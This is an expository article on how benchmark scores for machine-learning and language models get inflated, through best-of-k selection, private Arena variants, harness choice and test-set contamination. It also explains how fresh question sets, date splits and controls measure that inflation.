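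Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives teams less feedback. The leaderboard shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Teams then learn almost nothing from most submissions, and the guaranteed limit on the leaderboard's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But the guarantee is of little use on a small test. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when test examples are few.

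Most research teams, unlike this attacker, change one thing at a time and end up with similar models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that ImageNet models agreed in their predictions far more than their accuracies alone would imply. So did the variants produced by large automated searches over settings. They then proved that such agreement limits overfitting. If two models give the same answers to 95% of the questions, their scores can differ by luck only on the other 5%, so a thousand such models amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

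This explains why ordinary research did little harm to ImageNet, but it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately uses the score as a source of information. The Higgs team's semi-automatic tuning was a step toward using the score that way.

### How much the best of several attempts overstates

A developer can inflate a score without any attack, by testing several variants and reporting the best. Suppose there are k variants, all equally good, with a true accuracy of p. Each one's score on n questions is approximately

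$$\text{score}_i = p + SE \cdot Z_i $$

where SE is the standard error of one score and Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. If the draws are independent, the chance that all k of them fall below some value z is Φ(z) multiplied by itself k times. The average size of the largest draw follows from this:

$$m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, k\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{k-1}\, dz$$

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at z. On average, the best score is too high by m_k standard errors. The integral gives an m_k of 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 2.75 for two hundred.

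If a developer tests ten variants on 200 questions and each has a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of each score is 3.2 points, and the best score will be about 5 points too high. The developer would then report 75%, although all ten variants would average 70% on fresh questions.

In practice the variants take the same test. If it happens to contain many easy questions, all their scores go up together, and choosing among them gains nothing from that shared luck. To include this, split each variant's luck into a shared part W and a private part V, with ρ as the correlation between two variants' scores:

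$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,V_i$$

W is the same for every variant and averages zero, so only the private part contributes to the bias:

$$\text{bias} = m_k \cdot SE \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

For 200 questions and 70% accuracy, this gives the following biases in percentage points:

| Variants tried | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
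| 10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

Wang's rule gives a correlation of one half for pairs of different models. Variants of a single model should usually be more alike, so the last column is more realistic for a developer tuning one model.

A developer who has kept each variant's answers can calculate the bias without guessing ρ. For equally accurate variants, it is m_k√(d/(2n)), where d is the share of questions that exactly one of two variants gets right. If, for every pair of the ten variants, exactly one gets the right answer on 20 of the 200 questions, the best variant's score will be about 2.4 points too high on average.

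The correlation also stays below 1 if a model's answers vary between runs. Publishing the best of ten runs of one unchanged model therefore inflates the score too, though by less.

If the variants really differ in quality, the highest scorer is probably better than the average variant, so its lead is only partly luck. When real quality varies as much across variants as the luck specific to each one, about half of that lead is luck. If the developers of two models both reported the best of ten similar variants, the biases roughly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other to get the gain. If the numbers of variants differ, an evaluator who knows both can correct for the difference.

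*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a warning from the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition built on visual puzzles, that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 independent entries all had a true accuracy of 50%, the best would score about 19 points above that. The real entries were neither independent nor equally good, so 19 points is far too high an estimate for the actual contest. Keeping the tasks secret prevents contamination, but people can still choose models by their scores.

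### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user sees two anonymous answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The prompts don't come from a fixed list that a model could memorize, but a provider can still enter several variants and keep the one with the highest rating.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the Arena let a small group of preferred providers test several variants of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their match-ups. Singh and colleagues also entered several variants of their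 own in the real Arena and gained an advantage in the rankings even when the variants were identical or nearly so.

If the variants receive thousands of votes, most of the simulated 100-point gain must come from real differences between them. In close match-ups, the standard error of a rating is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, this is 6.3 points, so the best of ten identical variants would be rated about 10 points too high. Luck alone would produce a 100-point advantage only if each variant got about 30 votes.

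The Arena's operators made much the same objection in their 2025 reply. They argued that a provider that tries several different models and releases the strongest has found a better model. They added that their policy on testing before release had been public since March 2024, and that a provider that submits fewer models is not being treated unfairly. They declined to publish scores for unreleased models, because outsiders could not check them, but were open to changing how the Arena chooses which models to show voters.

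This reply accounts for much of the 100 points but not for the smaller advantage from luck, which can still decide the order of closely ranked models. It also holds only if the public gets the winning variant. For Llama 4, Meta entered a version customised for conversation that differed from the one it released, and the Arena announced in April 2025 that it was updating its policies as a result.

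### One model, two harnesses, 30 points apart

A developer also chooses the harness, and this choice can change a score much more than luck does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another.

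ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which the organisation introduced together for the previous Astra model. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

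In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the test harness should keep a model's private reasoning between moves and summarise old moves. The harness in use at the time discarded the reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI notes that it uses the same settings in its own products.

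ARC Prize wanted a comparison that did not depend on any provider's features. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported its answer to OpenAI, which was that a single standard approach keeps the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, since a customer choosing a product wants to know what the whole system can do, while somebody comparing models wants everything else to stay the same. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. These are the figures that it and Faisal give, in per cent:

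| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the first column but only 0.1 points higher in the second, where there was almost no room left to improve. Comparing scores across columns is more misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in the second column appears to beat Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% in the first by almost 19 points, but on the standard harness GPT-6.2 Astra is 11 points behind.

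TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the standard harness.

The benefit of a general memory feature, unlike the luck in a best-of-ten score, is likely to recur on new games, provided the evaluator uses the same harness. A harness built around particular games may not help on others. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

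Selection can also occur within each harness. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. The highest score came from the third-highest effort level, while maximum effort scored 98.6%. The 99.9% figure is therefore the best of six, and part of its 1.3-point lead over maximum effort may be chance. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort levels, so a comparison there also has to state the effort level.

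Developers' comparison tables often mix scores from different setups. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced many of the figures in four launch announcements from September 2026 to rivals' reports and public leaderboards. A developer may therefore have searched at length for good settings for its new model, but taken a competitor's older score from somebody else's setup. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Meta's scores are much higher for both models, but Claude Opus 5 leads by 3.6 points instead of 7.3.

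Published scores can also change after a launch. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" to repeat an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation: models, settings and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a release. Chen proposes that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

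### What a developer should disclose

An evaluator needs the following from the developer to judge how much of a gain came from the number of attempts or the choice of harness:

- how many models, checkpoints (saved stages of training), prompts and settings the developer scored on this test, including the ones it discarded, with their scores
- how it picked the reported one, and whether it fixed that rule before seeing the results
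- how many times it ran the chosen model, with the average and the spread as well as the best run
- the result on each question, or at least the number of questions and how often the variants disagreed
- the harness and its version, including prompts, tools, memory handling, reasoning effort, limits on time and tokens, retries, and what happened to runs that crashed
- the source of every competitor's score, and any differences in harness or grader
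- whether the tested model is exactly the one on sale
- what changed, and why, if the developer later revised a score

When a developer will not give the number of attempts, an evaluator can run the released model several more times on the same questions to see whether the published score was a lucky run. Checking whether the developer picked a variant that happened to suit those questions requires new ones, because such a variant will do well on the original questions again.

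## Comparing model families on newly written maths questions

The best-known fresh set for a language-model benchmark is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI commissioned in 2024 as a replica of GSM8K. OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, with about 8,500 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 it was a standard test of mathematical reasoning, and its problems and solutions had been on the web for three years. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured how far scores fell when models had to solve the new problems in GSM1k.

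### Matching GSM1k to GSM8K

Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem with that number of steps, without help from a chatbot. Another annotator solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded it if the two answers differed. After a final audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems were left. Models tend to do worse with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's. The final set had 1,205 problems and cost about $180,000 to make.

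This method avoids the main fault of ImageNet-V2, because neither the number of steps nor the size of an answer depends on a noisy vote. But the number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, and discarding problems on which two people disagree probably removes some hard ones along with the faulty ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the match in difficulty in three ways.

Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem in sets of five, where the other four came from GSM8K, and were paid for correct answers. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference is within the range of chance.

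They also gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible from each set. People solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier. But with so few people, the difference has a standard error of roughly 0.4 problems, so GSM1k could also be somewhat harder.

Finally, they tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found almost no difference between scores on the two sets. This would be the most convincing check if the models could solve the problems. But a model that can solve almost nothing will score near zero on easy and hard tests alike, and the largest GPT-2 scored 0.9% on GSM8K and 0.7% on GSM1k.

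### Uneven drops

Zhang and colleagues ran 63 models on GSM8K and GSM1k between April and July 2024, with the same harness and prompt style. Yi-6B-Chat dropped the most, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families lost points in almost every size and version, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The frontier models of the time lost little or nothing. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k.

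The contrast is clearest among models with similar GSM8K scores:

| Model | GSM8K, % | GSM1k, % | Level drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5 | 77.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 79.2 | 79.3 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |
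| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 |

Every model gets the same questions, so if GSM1k were simply harder, all eight models should have lost a similar number of points, as the image classifiers did on ImageNet-V2. Contamination and tuning depend on what each developer did, so they can inflate one model's score by seven points and leave another's unchanged. Among the 14 models that scored between 75% and 83% on GSM8K, the drops in score on GSM1k span 11 points, whereas chance alone would typically spread them over five or six.

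These models' similar starting scores matter because harder questions lower scores near 100% by fewer points than other scores. If every developer had trained on GSM8K to the same extent, the comparison would not reveal that training, because the uniform drop would look like the effect of harder questions. The comparison could also wrongly suggest such training if the new questions differ in some feature, such as wording, that lowers one family's scores more than another's.

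The choice of prompt can change how much a model's score drops on new problems. Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole comparison with a different prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's advantage on the new problems disappeared. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from 18.7% to 76.0% on GSM8K, probably because the first prompt led it to write answers in a form that the grader did not recognise. Its drop went from −3.1 points, meaning it scored higher on the new problems, to 6.4. Math-Shepherd lost about seven points with either prompt. A drop in one model with one prompt is therefore weak evidence, but it becomes much stronger if it recurs across the model's family and with other prompts.

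### What happened to the gains

Zhang and colleagues report level drops, but their scores also give gain retentions:

| Comparison | Lead on GSM8K, points | Lead on GSM1k, points | Gain retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.1 | 17.9 | 1.05 |
| Phi-2 over Phi-1.5 | 24.2 | 23.0 | 0.95 |
| Math-Shepherd over Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 39.0 | 0.90 |
| Math-Shepherd over Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | −7.0 | −2.9 |

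The Phi models are among the most overfitted in the study, yet Phi-2 kept nearly all its gain over Phi-1.5 because both scores were inflated by similar amounts. Math-Shepherd kept 90% of its lead over Mistral-7B because seven points of inflation matter little in a lead of more than 40. But without those seven points, its small lead over Claude 3 Opus, whose GSM8K score was not inflated, became a large deficit. The lead changed by 9.4 points, about four standard errors even if we ignore the benefit of pairing. Small leads between models from different families are therefore most at risk, and they are common in launch announcements.

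### Was it memorisation?

If the models that dropped most had memorised GSM8K, they should find its text unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the average log-probability per character that a model gives to the test questions,

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where x_i is the i-th token (a word or piece of a word) and c is the number of characters. Models that gave the text a higher probability did tend to drop more. The paper's abstract puts the strength of this link at a Spearman r² of 0.36, while its analysis gives 0.36 as the rank correlation itself, which would make r² only 0.13. The other rank measure in the analysis, a Kendall's tau of 0.29, fits the weaker figure better.

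On either reading, most of the variation remains unexplained, and some models contradict the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B gave the test text the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, but their drops were almost the same, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models gave the text a high probability and their scores barely dropped, although their published training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is only part of the cause. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or picked checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

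Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the frontier models' small drops on the new questions. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers may have kept test data out of training more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation because of Mistral Large, which they describe as the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. They think it unlikely that Mistral would have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

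Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model can solve a share s of the problems unaided and has memorised the answers to a share m, chosen at random. Its score on the original set is then

$$s + m(1-s)$$

so memorisation adds m(1 − s). If m is 20%, a model that can solve half the problems gains ten points and one that can solve 90% gains two. A strong model may therefore show hardly any drop even though its training data was just as contaminated. If two models have memorised the same share, contamination actually hides part of the real difference between them, and gain retention is 1/(1 − m), or 1.25 in this example.

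This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Opus scored 20 points below the maximum on GSM8K and did not drop on the new questions, while one version of Phi-3-medium dropped 4.4 points from 86.9%. Careful filtering may have helped some developers. For a buyer, the score holds on new problems under either explanation, but only careful filtering implies that the model's other benchmark scores are uncontaminated too.

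Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and committed to releasing it by June 2025. It stops being a fresh set for any model trained after its release.

### A 21-point gain from random rewards

The same comparison can test a training method, with the model before training as the older model and the model after training as the newer one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The reward normally depends on whether the answer is correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced it with much worse signals and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

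| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though random rewards contain no information about mathematics. Llama and OLMo models, however, mostly did not improve or got worse under random rewards.

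Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorised the benchmark and that training only made the answers easier to retrieve. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out the missing 40% word for word for 54.6% of the questions, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is recitation, meaning that a model writes out test material that was not in its input. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the real question, about powers equal to 2²⁴, and solved it. On LiveMathBench, a set newer than the models, neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama completed any question from its first 60%.

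Wu and colleagues also counted correct answers to the truncated questions, 53.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison, because this version of Llama answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly. The instruction-tuned version answered 43.6% of the complete questions and 15.0% of the truncated ones correctly. Its score on the truncated questions was therefore about a third of its score on the complete ones, compared with about three quarters for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

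To see whether random rewards work without memorised answers, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates long arithmetic expressions from fractions, squares, cubes and whole numbers up to 100. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones. The answers often have many decimals, so the model would almost never receive an all-or-nothing reward, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers.

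With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the model made small, unreliable improvements on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

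The recitation test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500, but the training experiment is weaker evidence that this exposure caused the gain. RandomCalculation is new, but long decimal arithmetic is a different skill from competition mathematics, and Wu and colleagues changed the training questions and the reward scale along with the test. Random rewards may have failed on RandomCalculation because the model had no useful behaviour for training to strengthen.

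### Skill the model already had

Shao and colleagues point to one such habit, writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If those answers stayed as accurate as before, that change alone would raise the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. Without any training, forcing the model to begin with a sentence proposing Python raised its score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by more than 21 points.

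Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safety limit in the training algorithm. Clipping restrains a token's probability when it moves more than, say, 20% above or below its old value. A token that already has a probability of 85% would have to exceed 102% to reach the upper limit, so only the lower limit can affect it. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. Even if clipping is the cause, that doesn't show whether the gain comes from memorised answers or a habit of writing code, because clipping would strengthen either one as readily. Wu and colleagues use the same mechanism in their account.

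Evidence from other models suggests that poor reward signals can raise accuracy even when the questions have not been memorised. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such signals helped a Llama model too, though only on two kinds of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested public checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved at different stages of training, on newly generated school arithmetic. At one checkpoint, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a baseline of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, reaching 59% to 77.5%. Across the 12 checkpoints from that phase of training, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points at only three.

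In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. The score in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the instruction to solve a maths problem was kept, but no run got above 23% without it. The model can't have learned any mathematics from random tokens, so training must have brought out an ability it already had. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause of the Qwen gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

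On fresh questions, a gain from retrieving memorised answers should disappear, while a gain from writing more code should largely remain. The closest test so far comes from Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME, an American mathematics contest. Random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 contest. On the 2025 contest, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards other than the correct answer changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. This favours contamination as the explanation, but each contest has only 30 questions, too few to be conclusive.

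### Measuring the gain from a better starting point

Part of the 21-point gain only recovered performance the model could already reach with a different prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards raised Shao and colleagues' model from 49.4% to 70.8%, roughly what it would have scored with a plainer prompt. Shao and colleagues' post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that added 19.4 points by itself. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

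A developer can guard against this by finding the best prompt for the untrained model before measuring any gain. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends training a control model with random rewards and repeating the experiment on other model families. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored 7.7 points higher than the same model trained with random rewards, and about 6.3 points higher than the untrained model without its template, although the second figure compares scores from two teams' setups. With either correction, less than a third of the reported 29.1-point gain remains, and even that was measured on a benchmark the model can recite.

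## Comparing questions from before and after the training cutoff

A fresh set like GSM1k is expensive to write, but programming contests, mathematics competitions and software bug reports supply new, dated questions all year. In a **date split**, an evaluator scores a model separately on questions published before and after its training cutoff. If the score drops abruptly at the cutoff, contamination may have raised the score on the earlier questions.

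Developers don't always publish a training cutoff. When they don't, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's release date instead. Because a model is released after its true cutoff, the earlier group then includes some questions the model never saw, and the drop in scores from the earlier group to the later one looks smaller than it should.

### Steps in programming scores

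LiveCodeBench began in 2024 with 511 contest problems from May 2023 to May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder. Jain and colleagues had each model write ten programs per problem and measured the share that passed every test.

DeepSeek's largest base coding model (one not trained to follow instructions), released in September 2023, solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. LeetCode has only about 18 problems a month, so a monthly score can easily be ten points off, but chance can't explain a fall of 60 points. GPT-4o's LeetCode scores fell for problems published after its stated cutoff in late 2023. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

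GPT-4 Turbo's scores suggest that the falls did not happen because the later problems were harder. Its cutoff was April 2023, before the first problem appeared, and its scores changed little from month to month. If LeetCode had become much harder that autumn, GPT-4 Turbo should have lost points too. The falls also occurred mainly on LeetCode, while AtCoder scores stayed fairly level, as one would expect if the developers had collected problems from LeetCode but not AtCoder. The Claude 3 models had a cutoff in August 2023, within the period the problems cover, but their scores showed no clear drop after it.

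### Adding a control

GPT-4 Turbo works here as a control, meaning a model for which the dates make no difference to what it could have seen. A control's cutoff can be earlier than both periods, so that it saw none of the questions, or later than both, so that it could have seen all of them. If the control's score falls as well, the newer questions are probably harder. Subtracting its fall gives

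$$\text{corrected step} = (A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}})_{\text{tested}} - (A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}})_{\text{control}}$$

Here is an invented example. The tested model's cutoff is the end of June, and the control's is the following March.

| | January–June questions | July–December questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 62% | 50% | 12 |
| Control | 70% | 65% | 5 |
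| Corrected step | | | 7 |

Five of the twelve points come from harder questions, and the other seven may come from contamination. With 400 questions in each period, Wang's rule for paired comparisons gives those seven points a standard error of about 3.4 points, so they are only about two standard errors from zero.

A control with a later cutoff may be more contaminated with the January questions than with the December ones, because the January questions have had longer to spread across the web. Part of its five-point fall would then also come from contamination, and the corrected step would be too small. A control with an earlier cutoff avoids this problem, but it is usually an older and weaker model, which may lose a different number of points when questions get harder.

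If the control is the older model that the reported gain was measured against, the corrected step is also how many points the gain shrinks by on fresh questions.

### Dated slices of software tasks

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems, called issues, that users reported in public software projects. The agent changes the code, and the fix counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. The benchmark dates from 2023, and its most-used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that people checked.

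Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, collect new tasks of this kind automatically and run every model five times in the same harness. They compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April. GPT-4.1, released in April, was the only model whose score fell noticeably. Four other models came out before either period, so they can serve as controls:

| Model | January tasks, % | March–April tasks, % | Change, points |
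|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1 | 26.7 | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 19.1 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2 | 11.2 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.2 | 9.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 |

The controls rose by almost two points on average, so the newer tasks were no harder for them. After correcting for that rise, GPT-4.1 fell by about six points, which is weak evidence of contamination. The published percentages imply 117 tasks in the first period and 105 in the second, which gives the corrected fall a standard error of roughly five points. GPT-4.1 also had the largest fall of 13 tested configurations, and the largest of 13 results can look notable by chance. And if its training data ended before January, both groups of tasks were new to it, so the cutoff could not have caused the fall.

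Badertdinov and colleagues also give scores on SWE-bench Verified, so we can calculate gain retention. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on that benchmark, 39.7% to 35.2%. On the March–April tasks it was 0.6 points behind, so the retention is −0.13. The difference between the two gains, 5.1 points, has a standard error of about four points, so we can't rule out that the gain held in full.

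In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) report a much larger difference in scores. They collected 1,319 issues from 93 projects, dated January 2024 to April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness fixed 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified with the same settings. Zhang, He and colleagues suspect that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench. But a difference in difficulty could also account for much of the gap, because nobody checked the new issues by hand for clear descriptions and fair tests. People did check SWE-bench Verified this way, though its graders still have faults.

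Zhang, He and colleagues divided the new issues by project. The agent fixed 22.96% of the 216 issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of the 1,103 from other projects. The 4.1-point difference has a standard error of about 3.1, so it could be due to chance. The SWE-bench projects are also about twice as large as the others, and agents usually do worse on large projects, so familiarity with a project may help by more than four points. But the agent still scored 20 points lower on new issues from the SWE-bench projects than on SWE-bench Verified, so familiarity can't explain most of the original 24-point gap.

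When the new issues are split by date, the share that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed shows no clear jump or drop. It dipped slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and recovered in the first quarter of 2025. The model came out in February 2025, so it probably trained on few, if any, issues from that first quarter. Having older issues and their fixes on the web before training apparently gave it little help, although with about 260 issues a quarter, an advantage of a few percentage points could go unnoticed.

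SWE-rebench continued to add slices. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* covers the February 2026 results, on 57 tasks, and an earlier AI-Radar report covers January's, on 48:

| Model | January 2026, % | February 2026, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7 | 65.3 | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0 | 64.4 | +13.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1 | 62.8 | +20.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6 | 54.6 | +15.0 |
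| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0 | 54.4 | +14.4 |

All five scores rose by at least 13 points in a month, but both the tasks and the harness changed. AI Productivity reports that the February update dropped a limit of 80 steps per task and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt. An evaluator should therefore compare models within a slice rather than follow one model's score across slices. Even the leads are noisy with so few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GLM-5 shrank from 9.6 points to 2.5, but the standard error of that change is about nine points.

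### Human contestants as the control

Annual mathematics competitions provide a control without a second model, because thousands of people take the same exams. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, two American contests. They found the human score at each percentile in both years and plotted one year's scores against the other's as a line. If the top 1% of people scored lower in 2025, a model should have scored lower too. They then checked which models did better on the 2024 exams than the line predicted.

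Many models scored higher than expected on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20%. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, did so by about 40%. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, perhaps because it is less famous and its problems appear less often in training data. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that most leading models had been contaminated with AIME 2024.

AIME is so short that a model's change between years has a standard error of around ten points. An excess of 10 to 20 points in one model could therefore be chance. An excess across many models could be too, because they all answered the same 60 questions. If the 2024 exam happened to have more problems that suit language models but not people, every model would be above the line, and the human control couldn't correct for that. QwQ-Preview's excess is too large for this explanation, and the difference between AIME and HMMT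 also points to contamination.

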